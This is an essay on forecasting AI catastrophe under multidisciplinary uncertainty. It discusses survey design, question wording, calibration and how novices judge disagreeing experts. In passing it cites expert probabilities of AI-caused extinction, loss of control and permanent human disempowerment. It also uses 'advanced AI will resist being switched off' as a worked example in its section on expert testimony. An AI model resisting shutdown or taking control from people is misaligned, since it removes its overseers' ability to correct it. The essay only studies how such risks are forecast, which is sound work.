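# Epistemic humility in forecasting AI when the expertise spans many disciplines

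## Why no single discipline owns the question

People who forecast the long-run effects of artificial intelligence disagree widely about when it will transform the world and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. The institute's own expert panel gives a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by 2050, and four AI models that the institute uses as forecasters give 6%. The gap is wider than it looks, because extinction ought to be less likely than the death of at least 10% of humanity.

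Epistemic humility means being no more confident in a belief than one's evidence and competence justify. In AI forecasting, competence is harder to acquire than evidence because the evidence comes from many disciplines and nobody has mastered them all.

Forecasts of timing usually concern transformative AI, which would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Authors set different thresholds for this, and some forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead, roughly a system that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects AGI by 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute counts AGI as having arrived once more than half of its panel agrees.

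A person's p(doom) is their probability that AI causes extinction or something comparably bad. It depends on timing, because a dangerous system must exist before it can do harm, and faster progress leaves less time to prepare. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert considers a global AI catastrophe about five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow.

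### The fields behind a date

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (2021) lists the questions he and his colleagues had worked through to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, along with the fields relevant to each. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had produced many of the technical reports he drew on.

| Question | Fields |
| --- | --- |
| Are AI systems becoming more impressive over time? | AI, history of AI |
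| How do AI models compare with animal and human brains? | AI, neuroscience |
| How do AI capabilities compare with those of animals? | AI, ethology (the study of animal behaviour) |
| What would it cost to train a large system for a difficult task, judging by past systems? | AI, curve-fitting |
| What can one infer from only the years, researchers and money spent so far? | Philosophy, probability |
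| How likely is explosive economic growth this century? | Growth economics, economic history |
| What was past hype about AI like? | History |

Forecasting a date for transformative AI brings these fields together. Bio Anchors, one of the reports Karnofsky relied on, estimates what it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things people do, and when that would become cheap enough for someone to pay for it. Neuroscience supplies the size of the brain in computing terms, AI research supplies the pattern of training costs, and assumptions about prices and budgets supply the year. The result was about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2055 and 80% by 2100. Another report set nearly all of this aside and used only how long people had been trying, how much they had invested and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. It gave 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Choosing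 between 80% and 20% means deciding how much weight to give neuroscience and curve-fitting relative to bare probability theory, and no field trains people to make that decision. Karnofsky settled on about two-thirds by 2100.

Specialists checked the parts of Karnofsky's forecast. Machine learning researchers reviewed Bio Anchors, neuroscientists reviewed the estimate of the brain's computation, economists reviewed a report on explosive growth (the world economy growing more than 30% a year), and academics who study uncertainty reviewed the bare-probability report. The reviewers disagreed with some of what they read, though Karnofsky found no case where a report contradicted a clear expert consensus. He names no reviewer for the last step, combining the parts into his own overall odds, and it is hard to say who would have been qualified. He concludes that no obvious job or credential makes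 someone an expert on when transformative AI will come.

AI researchers have some of the relevant expertise, but Karnofsky objects that building systems and forecasting them are different activities. He compares relying on the builders to letting solar-energy or oil companies forecast climate change. He also noticed that researchers gave much later dates when a survey worded the question slightly differently, which suggests that many of them had no settled view. Researchers also disagree about the risk, so deferring to them would not yield a single estimate. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the commentator Richard Hanania, cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

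Karnofsky doubts that forecasting transformative AI is a natural subject for an academic field. Political scientists study how governments and voters interact, and economists study why recessions happen. AI forecasting seems to him more like predicting who will win an election or whether a price will go up, which involves using whatever helps from several subjects to answer one specific question. He concedes that climate science is an academic field that invests heavily in forecasting, so AI forecasting could conceivably become one too.

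AI forecasts are harder to check than those of election modellers and traders, who soon learn whether they were right. Philip Tetlock, a leading researcher on forecasting, tells forecasters to set a measurable outcome and a deadline, and then wait. Tim Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is an unsatisfactory test when the prediction is that everyone will die.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) go further than Karnofsky, arguing that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mainly about history and philosophy, and only in small part about technical fact. Anyone who takes a side must make assumptions about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead one can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will keep accelerating. Their example is the long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts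 runaway progress, and Theodore Modis, whose early research supplied much of Kurzweil's data. Kurzweil thinks the trend is exponential, while Modis thinks it is the middle of an S-curve that will flatten, and knowing how computer chips work is not enough to tell which of them is right. Fisher and Severini therefore want philosophers of history and technology, epistemologists and political theorists to count as experts too.

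They probably understate how much evidence can help settle such disputes. They report that Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected the share of users to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%. This doesn't refute S-curves in general, but it does refute that one, and a forecast about AI contains many claims that are just as narrow.

### What a forecast of catastrophe adds

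To forecast whether powerful AI will cause mass death, a forecaster has to work out how it could do so, not just when it will arrive. Most of the possible ways involve subjects outside the forecaster's own field. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI might come to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The most common answers were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. People who study industrial accidents know how a small fault spreads through a power grid. Assessing the cyberattacks requires expertise in computer security, and assessing the military systems requires some knowledge of how armed forces behave in a crisis.

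For the working paper *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers recruited 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A machine learning researcher can find out whether a model passes the test, but estimating how a pass would change the frequency of epidemics requires knowledge of laboratories and the people who might misuse them.

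Whether any of this ends with a tenth of humanity dead depends partly on politics and law, because it depends on how societies respond. Optimists and pessimists on the institute's panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk. They disagreed about the death toll because some expected smaller disasters to push governments to adopt protective rules first. The panel also forecast when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, a question on which expertise in neural networks confers no special authority. Some members pointed to powers in the European Union's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026, and others replied that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than its publication.

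Specialists also disagree about which AI risks matter most. *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (IDM) describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 272 experts from 37 countries named their top three concerns among 24 kinds of AI risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, slightly ahead of power centralisation and disinformation. A forecaster who consulted only security specialists would miss much of what worries other experts.

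### What has changed since 2021

Karnofsky's claim that no large institutions worked on this sort of question was fair. A year earlier, in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) had described a very diverse field with little work in it and no published agreement on its direction. They tried to draw up a research agenda through a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions in rounds and see a summary of one another's answers between rounds. Fifteen of the 32 people they invited took part, most of them with experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting. Their first question was whether forecasting AI progress was, or could be, a well-defined research topic.

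The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group that answers new questions in successive waves. Respondents to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists, 97 research staff from policy think tanks and 58 superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. The organisers evidently thought that one discipline was not enough. The experts still disagreed with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that this disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty for the other half.

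There are also dedicated forecasting groups, such as Sentinel, which draws its forecasters from a successful team called Samotsvety. Sentinel follows current events that could escalate into a global catastrophe and alerts an emergency team when the danger seems high enough. It deliberately works on the time-scales where human judgement does best, so it largely doesn't address questions about 2050.

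AI systems are the newest forecasters. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting skill. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The four models in the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) each do their own web research and update their catastrophe forecasts every week.

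A language model has been trained on more neuroscience, law and economic history than any person could read, so it may come closer than anyone to covering Karnofsky's list. But the Metaculus contest used questions that resolved within the season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an earlier test by the institute in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?". Estimates of catastrophe depend heavily on such questions. The four models also disagree, with estimates ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for a catastrophe by 2050. There are still no experts on the whole question, although the institutions Karnofsky found missing now exist.

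### Probability, calibration and humility

A probability here expresses a degree of belief, because the world will reach 2050 only once and nobody can count how often it goes badly. Someone who gives catastrophe a 6% chance would be as willing to bet on it as on drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, six of them red, assuming either bet could be paid out.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so about 20% of the events they give a 20% chance happen. Calibration is measured over many forecasts, and one outcome reveals little about it. Suppose 2050 passes without an AI catastrophe. A forecaster who put the risk at 2% gave no catastrophe a 98% chance, and one who put it at 25% gave no catastrophe a 75% chance. The result favours the first forecaster by a factor of only about 1.3.

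Superforecasters have long track records on questions with shorter time horizons. In 2015, the Hindustan Times recounts, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days. That is impressive, but 300 days is a small part of the way to 2050. Domain experts are recognised for their knowledge of one relevant subject, whatever their forecasting record. The organisers of a 2022 tournament on existential risk brought both groups together and, in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, credited them with different claims to knowledge about the future.

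Epistemic humility limits how confident a forecaster should be. A very low probability can look modest, but it expresses high confidence that something won't happen. A forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.1% is 99.9% sure that no path through infrastructure, weapons or laboratories will lead to one, and being that sure requires considerable knowledge of all three. The low estimate may be correct, but it needs support like any other estimate.

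Defaulting to 50% does not help. Suppose a person gives a 50% chance to an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, because nobody knows, and for the same reason gives a 50% chance that AI kills everyone by then. Together, these answers imply that any AI catastrophe large enough to kill a tenth of humanity is certain to kill the rest, a strong claim that the person has no basis for making.

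The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger case for declining to give a number. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that no validated model or method supports estimates of existential risk from AI, and that governments should not base policy on them. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP. Their argument about policy leaves open what a person should believe, and someone who declines to give a number will still either prepare for the danger or ignore it.

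Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer and Nobel laureate, took a different approach in a BBC interview that Harford quotes. He called an estimate of 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". People can dispute the 10%, but Hinton stated his doubt along with the number, so listeners can take both into account.

The example from here on is a catastrophe, with AI as its proximate cause, that kills at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2050. Anyone who wants a defensible probability for it must settle the exact wording of the question, decide who is expert on which part, check how forecasters have done before, combine judgements from several fields and respond to the disagreement that remains. They must then decide whether and how to state the result, and what to do about it.

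## Fixing what is being forecast

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely two kinds of AI disaster were by 2050. The median forecast was 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and 2% for AI directly causing the death of more than 10% of humanity. The same panel answered both questions in the same survey, so the thirtyfold gap comes from the size of the event.

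Deadlines matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 10 September the AI models in AIRO, its automated forecasting project, gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months and a 12.3% chance by 2100. Without the dates, a reader could mistake these numbers for the views of opposing camps.

Estimates of AI risk often circulate without these details. SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives two estimates of the chance of human extinction: about one half from Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at least 10% from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Neither estimate has a deadline. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic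 and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His statement includes no probability or date, and people could lose control of AI without a tenth of humanity dying.

### What the published figures refer to

LEAP and AIRO forecast almost the same event, which is also the running example. For AIRO, the institute reports the median forecast of the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what AI models can do. At launch the four were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Better models replace them as they appear, so the headline risk can change because a new model has joined or because something has happened in the world. By October Harford was reporting less than 5% for 2050, down from 6% at launch.

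The experts in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study who ranked 24 kinds of AI risk also estimated how badly each might turn out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that they answered in three rounds in late 2025. According to the researchers' summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts spread their probabilities over a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and privacy.

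Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in California, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The team thinks the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

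| Respondents and date | Event | Deadline and probability | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 (medians) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AIRO's four AI models, 10 September 2026 | A catastrophe with AI as its proximate cause kills at least 10% of the world's population | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 (medians) | Forecasting Research Institute |
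| 272 experts in the MIT study, late 2025 | A given AI risk leads to more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage or a comparable harm | Above 10% by 2030 for 18 of the 24 risks, if nobody adds new safety measures (means) | MIT |
| AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline: median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
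| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | Human extinction | 25% within the "next few decades" | Forecasting Research Institute |

A disaster that kills a million people counts as catastrophic in the MIT study, whereas the death of 10% of humanity would mean more than 800 million deaths. Some outcomes that qualify as catastrophic need not kill anybody, since MIT FutureTech's published severity scale puts a total surveillance state and global democratic collapse at the same top level. One person could therefore consistently assign a probability of more than 10% to a catastrophe in the MIT sense by 2030 and 0.3% to the death of 10% of humanity by then.

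The MIT figures also can't be added up to get a total risk. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all 18 described the same disaster, it would be 10%. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against combining the figures because the categories overlap.

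The AI Impacts event overlaps with the LEAP event, the running example, but each includes outcomes the other excludes. If AI systems took permanent control of the world without killing anyone, that would count as disempowerment in the AI Impacts event but fall outside the LEAP event. An AI-caused war that killed two billion people, after which the survivors rebuilt, would count only as the LEAP event. So the researchers' 10% can't serve as an estimate of the LEAP event, whatever deadline they had in mind.

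It also matters whether a figure is a mean or a median. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean is nearly double the median because a minority gave very high answers. Because people tend to choose round numbers, the median can jump from one to another when opinion shifts only slightly. It rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, just enough to put the median at 10%.

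Amodei's figure is for extinction, so his answer to the running example would be at least 25% if his "few decades" end by 2050. That is more than 12 times the LEAP figure. But the institute is paraphrasing him, so the exact event he had in mind is worth checking before anyone uses the number.

### How wording moves the answer

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked other researchers about "full automation of labour", when machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than high-level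 machine intelligence.

The researchers' combined forecasts gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, 69 years later. The gap had been 104 years in the 2022 survey, and Portfolio reports that it was still 56 years in the 2024 survey, with dates of 2042 and 2098. This affects the running example because its deadline, 2050, falls between the two dates. A forecaster who starts from 2042 has to account for eight years of superhuman machines before the deadline, while one who starts from 2098 does not.

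Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named another they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about concrete jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have imagined employers actually replacing their workers, although the question was only about what would be feasible.

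Asking for a year instead of a probability also had a large effect. Some respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a given probability, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years. Others gave its probability by a given year, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years. Grace and colleagues weighted the two formats equally because they had no way of knowing which was more accurate.

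Three groups of respondents each answered a different version of the question about extinction or comparable disempowerment. The median answer was 5% when the question concerned "future AI advances" in general, and 10% when it concerned only humans' inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Nobody contradicted themselves, since different people answered each version, but the groups' answers were inconsistent with each other. Perhaps mentioning a mechanism made the outcome easier to picture. The third group answered the general question with a limit of 100 years, and their median was also 5%. Either most respondents expected any such disaster within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

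These differences are small next to those in an experiment that Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023. As Grace and colleagues describe it, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Six orders of magnitude is the difference between 10% and 1 in 10 million. The estimates were much lower when people saw example odds for other improbable events. The examples may have reminded people how small the odds of rare events are, or they may have anchored people to low numbers. We can't tell from the experiment which estimates were closer to the truth.

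Expert surveys are not necessarily off by a factor of a million. Grace and colleagues think that expertise and quantitative training may protect AI researchers somewhat. They also found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, which makes their estimates less likely to fall to one in millions. The wording effects they measured among researchers were mostly around a factor of two, apart from the gap between tasks and occupations. But they did not try the example odds on the researchers, so the protection is only a reasonable guess. For surveys of the general public, a reader should check the answer format before giving the number any weight.

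A question's wording can also get lost when the results are reported. An early LEAP report stated that experts gave a 23% probability to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute had asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the state of AI most closely matched the rapid scenario. An expert who expects 23% of colleagues to choose that scenario might think it almost impossible that a majority will. After readers objected, the institute restored the original meaning, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. Anyone who had multiplied the 23% by the risk of catastrophe under rapid progress would have treated a predicted share of the panel as a probability.

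### Forecasts that already count on regulation

To estimate the risk in 2050, a forecaster has to guess what governments will do before then. The Forecasting Research Institute found that some of LEAP's panellists gave lower estimates because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules. A politician who cited the panel's 2% as evidence that these rules are unnecessary would be undermining an assumption that helped make the estimate low.

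The error can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will adopt effective rules, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.5% if they do and 8% if they don't. The overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 8% = 2%. If governments read the 2% and decide to do nothing, the same forecaster's estimate is 8%, which nobody could work out from the published 2%. LEAP's median also combines forecasts from people who expect regulation with forecasts from people who don't, so it gives no estimate of the risk without new rules.

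The MIT researchers dealt with this by asking about two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies continue what they already do and add no new AI-specific safety measures. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 in the first scenario to five in the second, although all 24 stayed above 5%. People can still mistake the business-as-usual figures for predictions, when an expert who gives a risk 10% in that scenario may fully expect governments to act.

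A forecast of the risk from AI "if governments regulate" may not show whether the forecaster thinks regulation helps. Governments are more likely to impose strict rules after frightening incidents, so the futures with strict rules may be the more dangerous ones. A forecaster who believes that regulation helps could therefore still give a higher risk with it than without it. A better question is how the risk would change if governments adopted a specific set of rules on a specific date, for reasons unrelated to the danger.

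In LEAP, the median expert put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Part of that difference may come from other things that forecasters expect alongside rapid progress, such as fiercer competition between companies, so slowing AI down might not lower the risk by the full four percentage points.

### Writing the question down

Anyone stating or comparing an estimate can avoid most of these problems by writing down the event, the threshold, the deadline, the causal role of AI and the assumption about policy.

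| Part of the question | Running example | Estimates under other choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | Deaths | AI researchers: median 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Threshold | At least 10% of humanity | LEAP: 62% for 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage |
| Deadline | 31 December 2050 | LEAP: 0.3% by 2030, 5% by 2100 |
| Role of AI | Proximate cause | LEAP: 4.2% for a catastrophe from any cause |
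| Policy | Whatever governments turn out to do | MIT: 18 risks above 10% with no new measures, five with pragmatic ones |

A forecast of deaths from a catastrophe needs a time window. LEAP's window is five years, which excludes a slow decline over several decades. Nearly 4% of humanity dies in any five-year period, so the count should include only deaths that the catastrophe causes.

Thresholds that accept either deaths or money are harder to interpret. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper defines a major AI-enabled terror event as one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. He and his co-authors took those thresholds from laws on advanced AI. LEAP's smaller disaster has nearly the same death toll but a damage figure 100 times as high. If the damage threshold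 is low enough, it can be met by events that are hardly disasters. One MIT panellist, quoted in PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, objected that 200 graphic designers losing a year's work at $50,000 each would already exceed $1 million. Their losses would total $10 million. The running example avoids this problem by counting only deaths.

"Proximate cause" leaves more room for interpretation. Suppose an AI early-warning system raises a false alarm and a government launches its nuclear weapons. AI is fairly clearly the proximate cause. Suppose instead that AI puts millions out of work, a government falls, and its successor starts a war ten years later. AI contributed, but it is too far back in the chain of causes to count. A terrorist who releases a virus that an AI model designed is a borderline case. Including it seems sensible because the virus would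 not have existed without the model, but two forecasters who decide this differently without saying so will give different numbers. Some of LEAP's panellists thought AI was becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it, while others saw the dangers from other sources as largely separate.

Ambiguity about AI's role has a limited effect on these forecasts, because the risk from AI cannot exceed the risk from all causes. For 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute gives LEAP's median as 2% for a catastrophe from AI and 4.2% for one from any cause. AIRO's models gave 6% and 8.5%. A looser definition of AI's role could therefore roughly double LEAP's AI figure at most, and would raise AIRO's by less than half.

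In the running example, forecasters give what they actually expect to happen, including any regulation they think likely. A forecaster whose number might influence legislation should also give a second forecast that assumes governments add nothing to the AI rules already in force.

The full question is how likely it is that, by 31 December 2050, a catastrophe with AI as its proximate cause will have killed, within five years of its start, at least 10% of the people alive when it began, given whatever governments do in the meantime. Even with wording this exact, cases will arise that nobody foresaw. LEAP had also asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos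 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models, though many people would call it a restriction on AI.

Once the question is fixed, some estimates that answer a different question can still limit the answer. A forecast of a narrower event by the same or an earlier deadline gives a minimum. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, so his probability for the running example must also be above 10%. A forecast of a broader event by the same or a later deadline gives a maximum, so LEAP's 62% for a much smaller disaster is a maximum for its answer here, though not a very useful one. The AI Impacts figure gives neither, because its event is broader in some ways and narrower in others. The MIT figures also give neither, because their lower threshold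 raises the probability while their earlier deadline lowers it.

That leaves 2% from LEAP, 6% from AIRO at its launch, more than 10% from Hubinger, and at least 25% from Amodei, if the paraphrase of him is right and his few decades end by 2050. These are forecasts of nearly the same thing, so differences in definition can't explain most of the gap between them.

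## Deciding who is an expert on which part

Nobody can personally check everything behind a 2% or a 25% estimate of AI catastrophe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) observed that he believed many things for which he had no evidence himself. He could imagine collecting the evidence for some of them, but not for all. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007) explains that the world is too big and one person's time and intellect too limited. Specialists are in the same position. A virologist who estimates the risk of an AI-designed epidemic has to trust machine learning researchers about what the models can do, and they have to trust her about how hard it is to grow a virus.

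In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) disagrees with Hardwig's view that a layperson who relies on an expert must do so blindly. A novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones. Goldman counts people as experts on a subject if they hold many more true beliefs about it than most people do and can use what they know to answer new questions. A reputation for expertise doesn't guarantee either, but it is usually all a novice can see.

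### Choosing between experts

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that can help a novice when experts disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified people think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Novices find it hard to judge experts by their arguments because only specialists can check many of the premises. A novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while a rival leaves several unanswered, which is a modest sign of greater knowledge. Quick, polished replies are a less reliable sign, since people can practise them. An outsider can check more than usual in the AI debate because much of the dispute, as Fisher and Severini argue, isn't technical. Only specialists can judge whether a neural network can hide what it is doing, but a reader needs no training in machine learning to notice that someone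 has assumed a trend will continue.

Counting experts is risky because some of them may be repeating others. Goldman shows why with a little probability theory. Let H be the claim that advanced AI will resist being switched off, and suppose that an expert, X, believes it. The weight of X's opinion is the ratio

P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false).

If a second expert, Y, agrees, a novice should multiply that ratio by

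P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

If Y copies everything X believes, Y always agrees, whether or not X is right, so Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y agrees 80% of the time in both cases. Y's opinion counts only if Y has some chance of noticing when X is wrong.

Suppose a novice gives a hypothesis H a 10% chance of being true, and an expert X is three times as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. Learning that X believes H raises the novice's probability to 25%. A second, equally reliable expert who reached the same view independently would raise it to 50%, but a thousand people who copied X would leave it at 25%.

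In May 2023 a long list of prominent people signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, that warned of extinction from AI. According to Fisher and Severini, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, responded as if it were the uniform assessment of experts. They also report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) hugely influenced elite opinion, so some of the signatories probably got their views from it. A signatory who read Bostrom, looked hard for errors and was persuaded still adds some evidence, but one who signed because a famous colleague had done so adds none. Sceptics can also copy one another, and a list of names seldom shows which people took their views from others without checking them.

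Credentials show that someone has mastered a field's methods to the satisfaction of people already in it. Geoffrey Hinton's Turing Award and Nobel Prize are excellent evidence that he understands neural networks, but much weaker evidence that he knows how governments will respond to a disaster.

Interests can distort judgement even when nobody is lying. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Evidence of bias is most useful when only one side is biased, but in the AI debate each side accuses the other. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that some of those who warn about AI are company heads hoping for regulation that would shut out competitors. The AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres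 trace enthusiasm for AI to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism. A novice may be able to use such charges to decide which claims to check, but not to settle who is right.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of who is an expert. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can therefore recognise an expert by waiting to check their predictions, without learning any astronomy. The running example won't be resolved until the end of 2050, but many of the claims it depends on, such as what the next models will be able to do, can be checked much sooner. Experts with good track records on those claims can also help to identify other experts, because they can judge work that a novice can't.

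These methods may still leave a novice stuck. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that novices have very little hope of settling a technical dispute themselves, but it challenges Goldman's alternative of judging the people who testify. The challenge has some force for AI catastrophe, because nobody has a track record on that question, which would be the best kind of evidence about whom to trust.

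### Nearly everyone is trespassing

Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for campaigning against nuclear weapons, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the treatment and concluded that it did not work. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses Pauling as one of his main examples of experts who pass judgement in fields where they lack the evidence or the skills of the people who work there. Ballantyne objects to experts holding confident opinions about another field, but not to their reading about it or asking questions in it.

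Pauling's mistake is easy to see because medicine has its own experts. Ballantyne is more worried about what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from at least two fields. For example, the question of what caused the mass extinction that killed off the dinosaurs involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. An expert in any one of these who answers with confidence is trespassing on the others, perhaps without noticing.

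The running example draws on even more fields, so nearly everyone who answers it is a trespasser. An economist trespasses by assuming that AI models will soon stop improving, and a machine learning researcher by assuming that governments won't react. Ballantyne argues that people who realise they lack another field's evidence or skills have a reason to be less confident, unless they have a good defence for trespassing.

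Trespassers might claim that the other field has nothing useful to offer. Ballantyne dismisses astrology on these grounds, though astrologers know things about it that he doesn't. But outsiders are usually bad at telling a worthless field from one they haven't understood. A machine learning researcher who dismisses the AI safety literature as science fiction may be right, but would have to read a good deal of it to know. Trespassers might also claim that evidence from their own field settles the matter, but then they need to explain why well-informed people still disagree.

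Ballantyne's survey of the psychological research gives little reason to expect that someone who reasons well about physics or elections will reason well about AI. Researchers have found much less evidence that skills carry over to distant subjects than to very similar tasks. In one experiment on similar tasks, boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. People also apply skills where they don't belong. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number. Adults can make the same sort of mistake when they fit a growth curve to AI progress because they know how to fit curves.

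Ballantyne suggests that experts learn the other field, or give confident answers only to the part of the question that falls within their own. An expert can also make a conditional claim. An economist who can't say whether AI will automate scientific research may be able to say how fast the economy would grow if it did. For questions that nobody can avoid answering, Ballantyne advises experts to "never trespass alone" and to work with people from the other fields.

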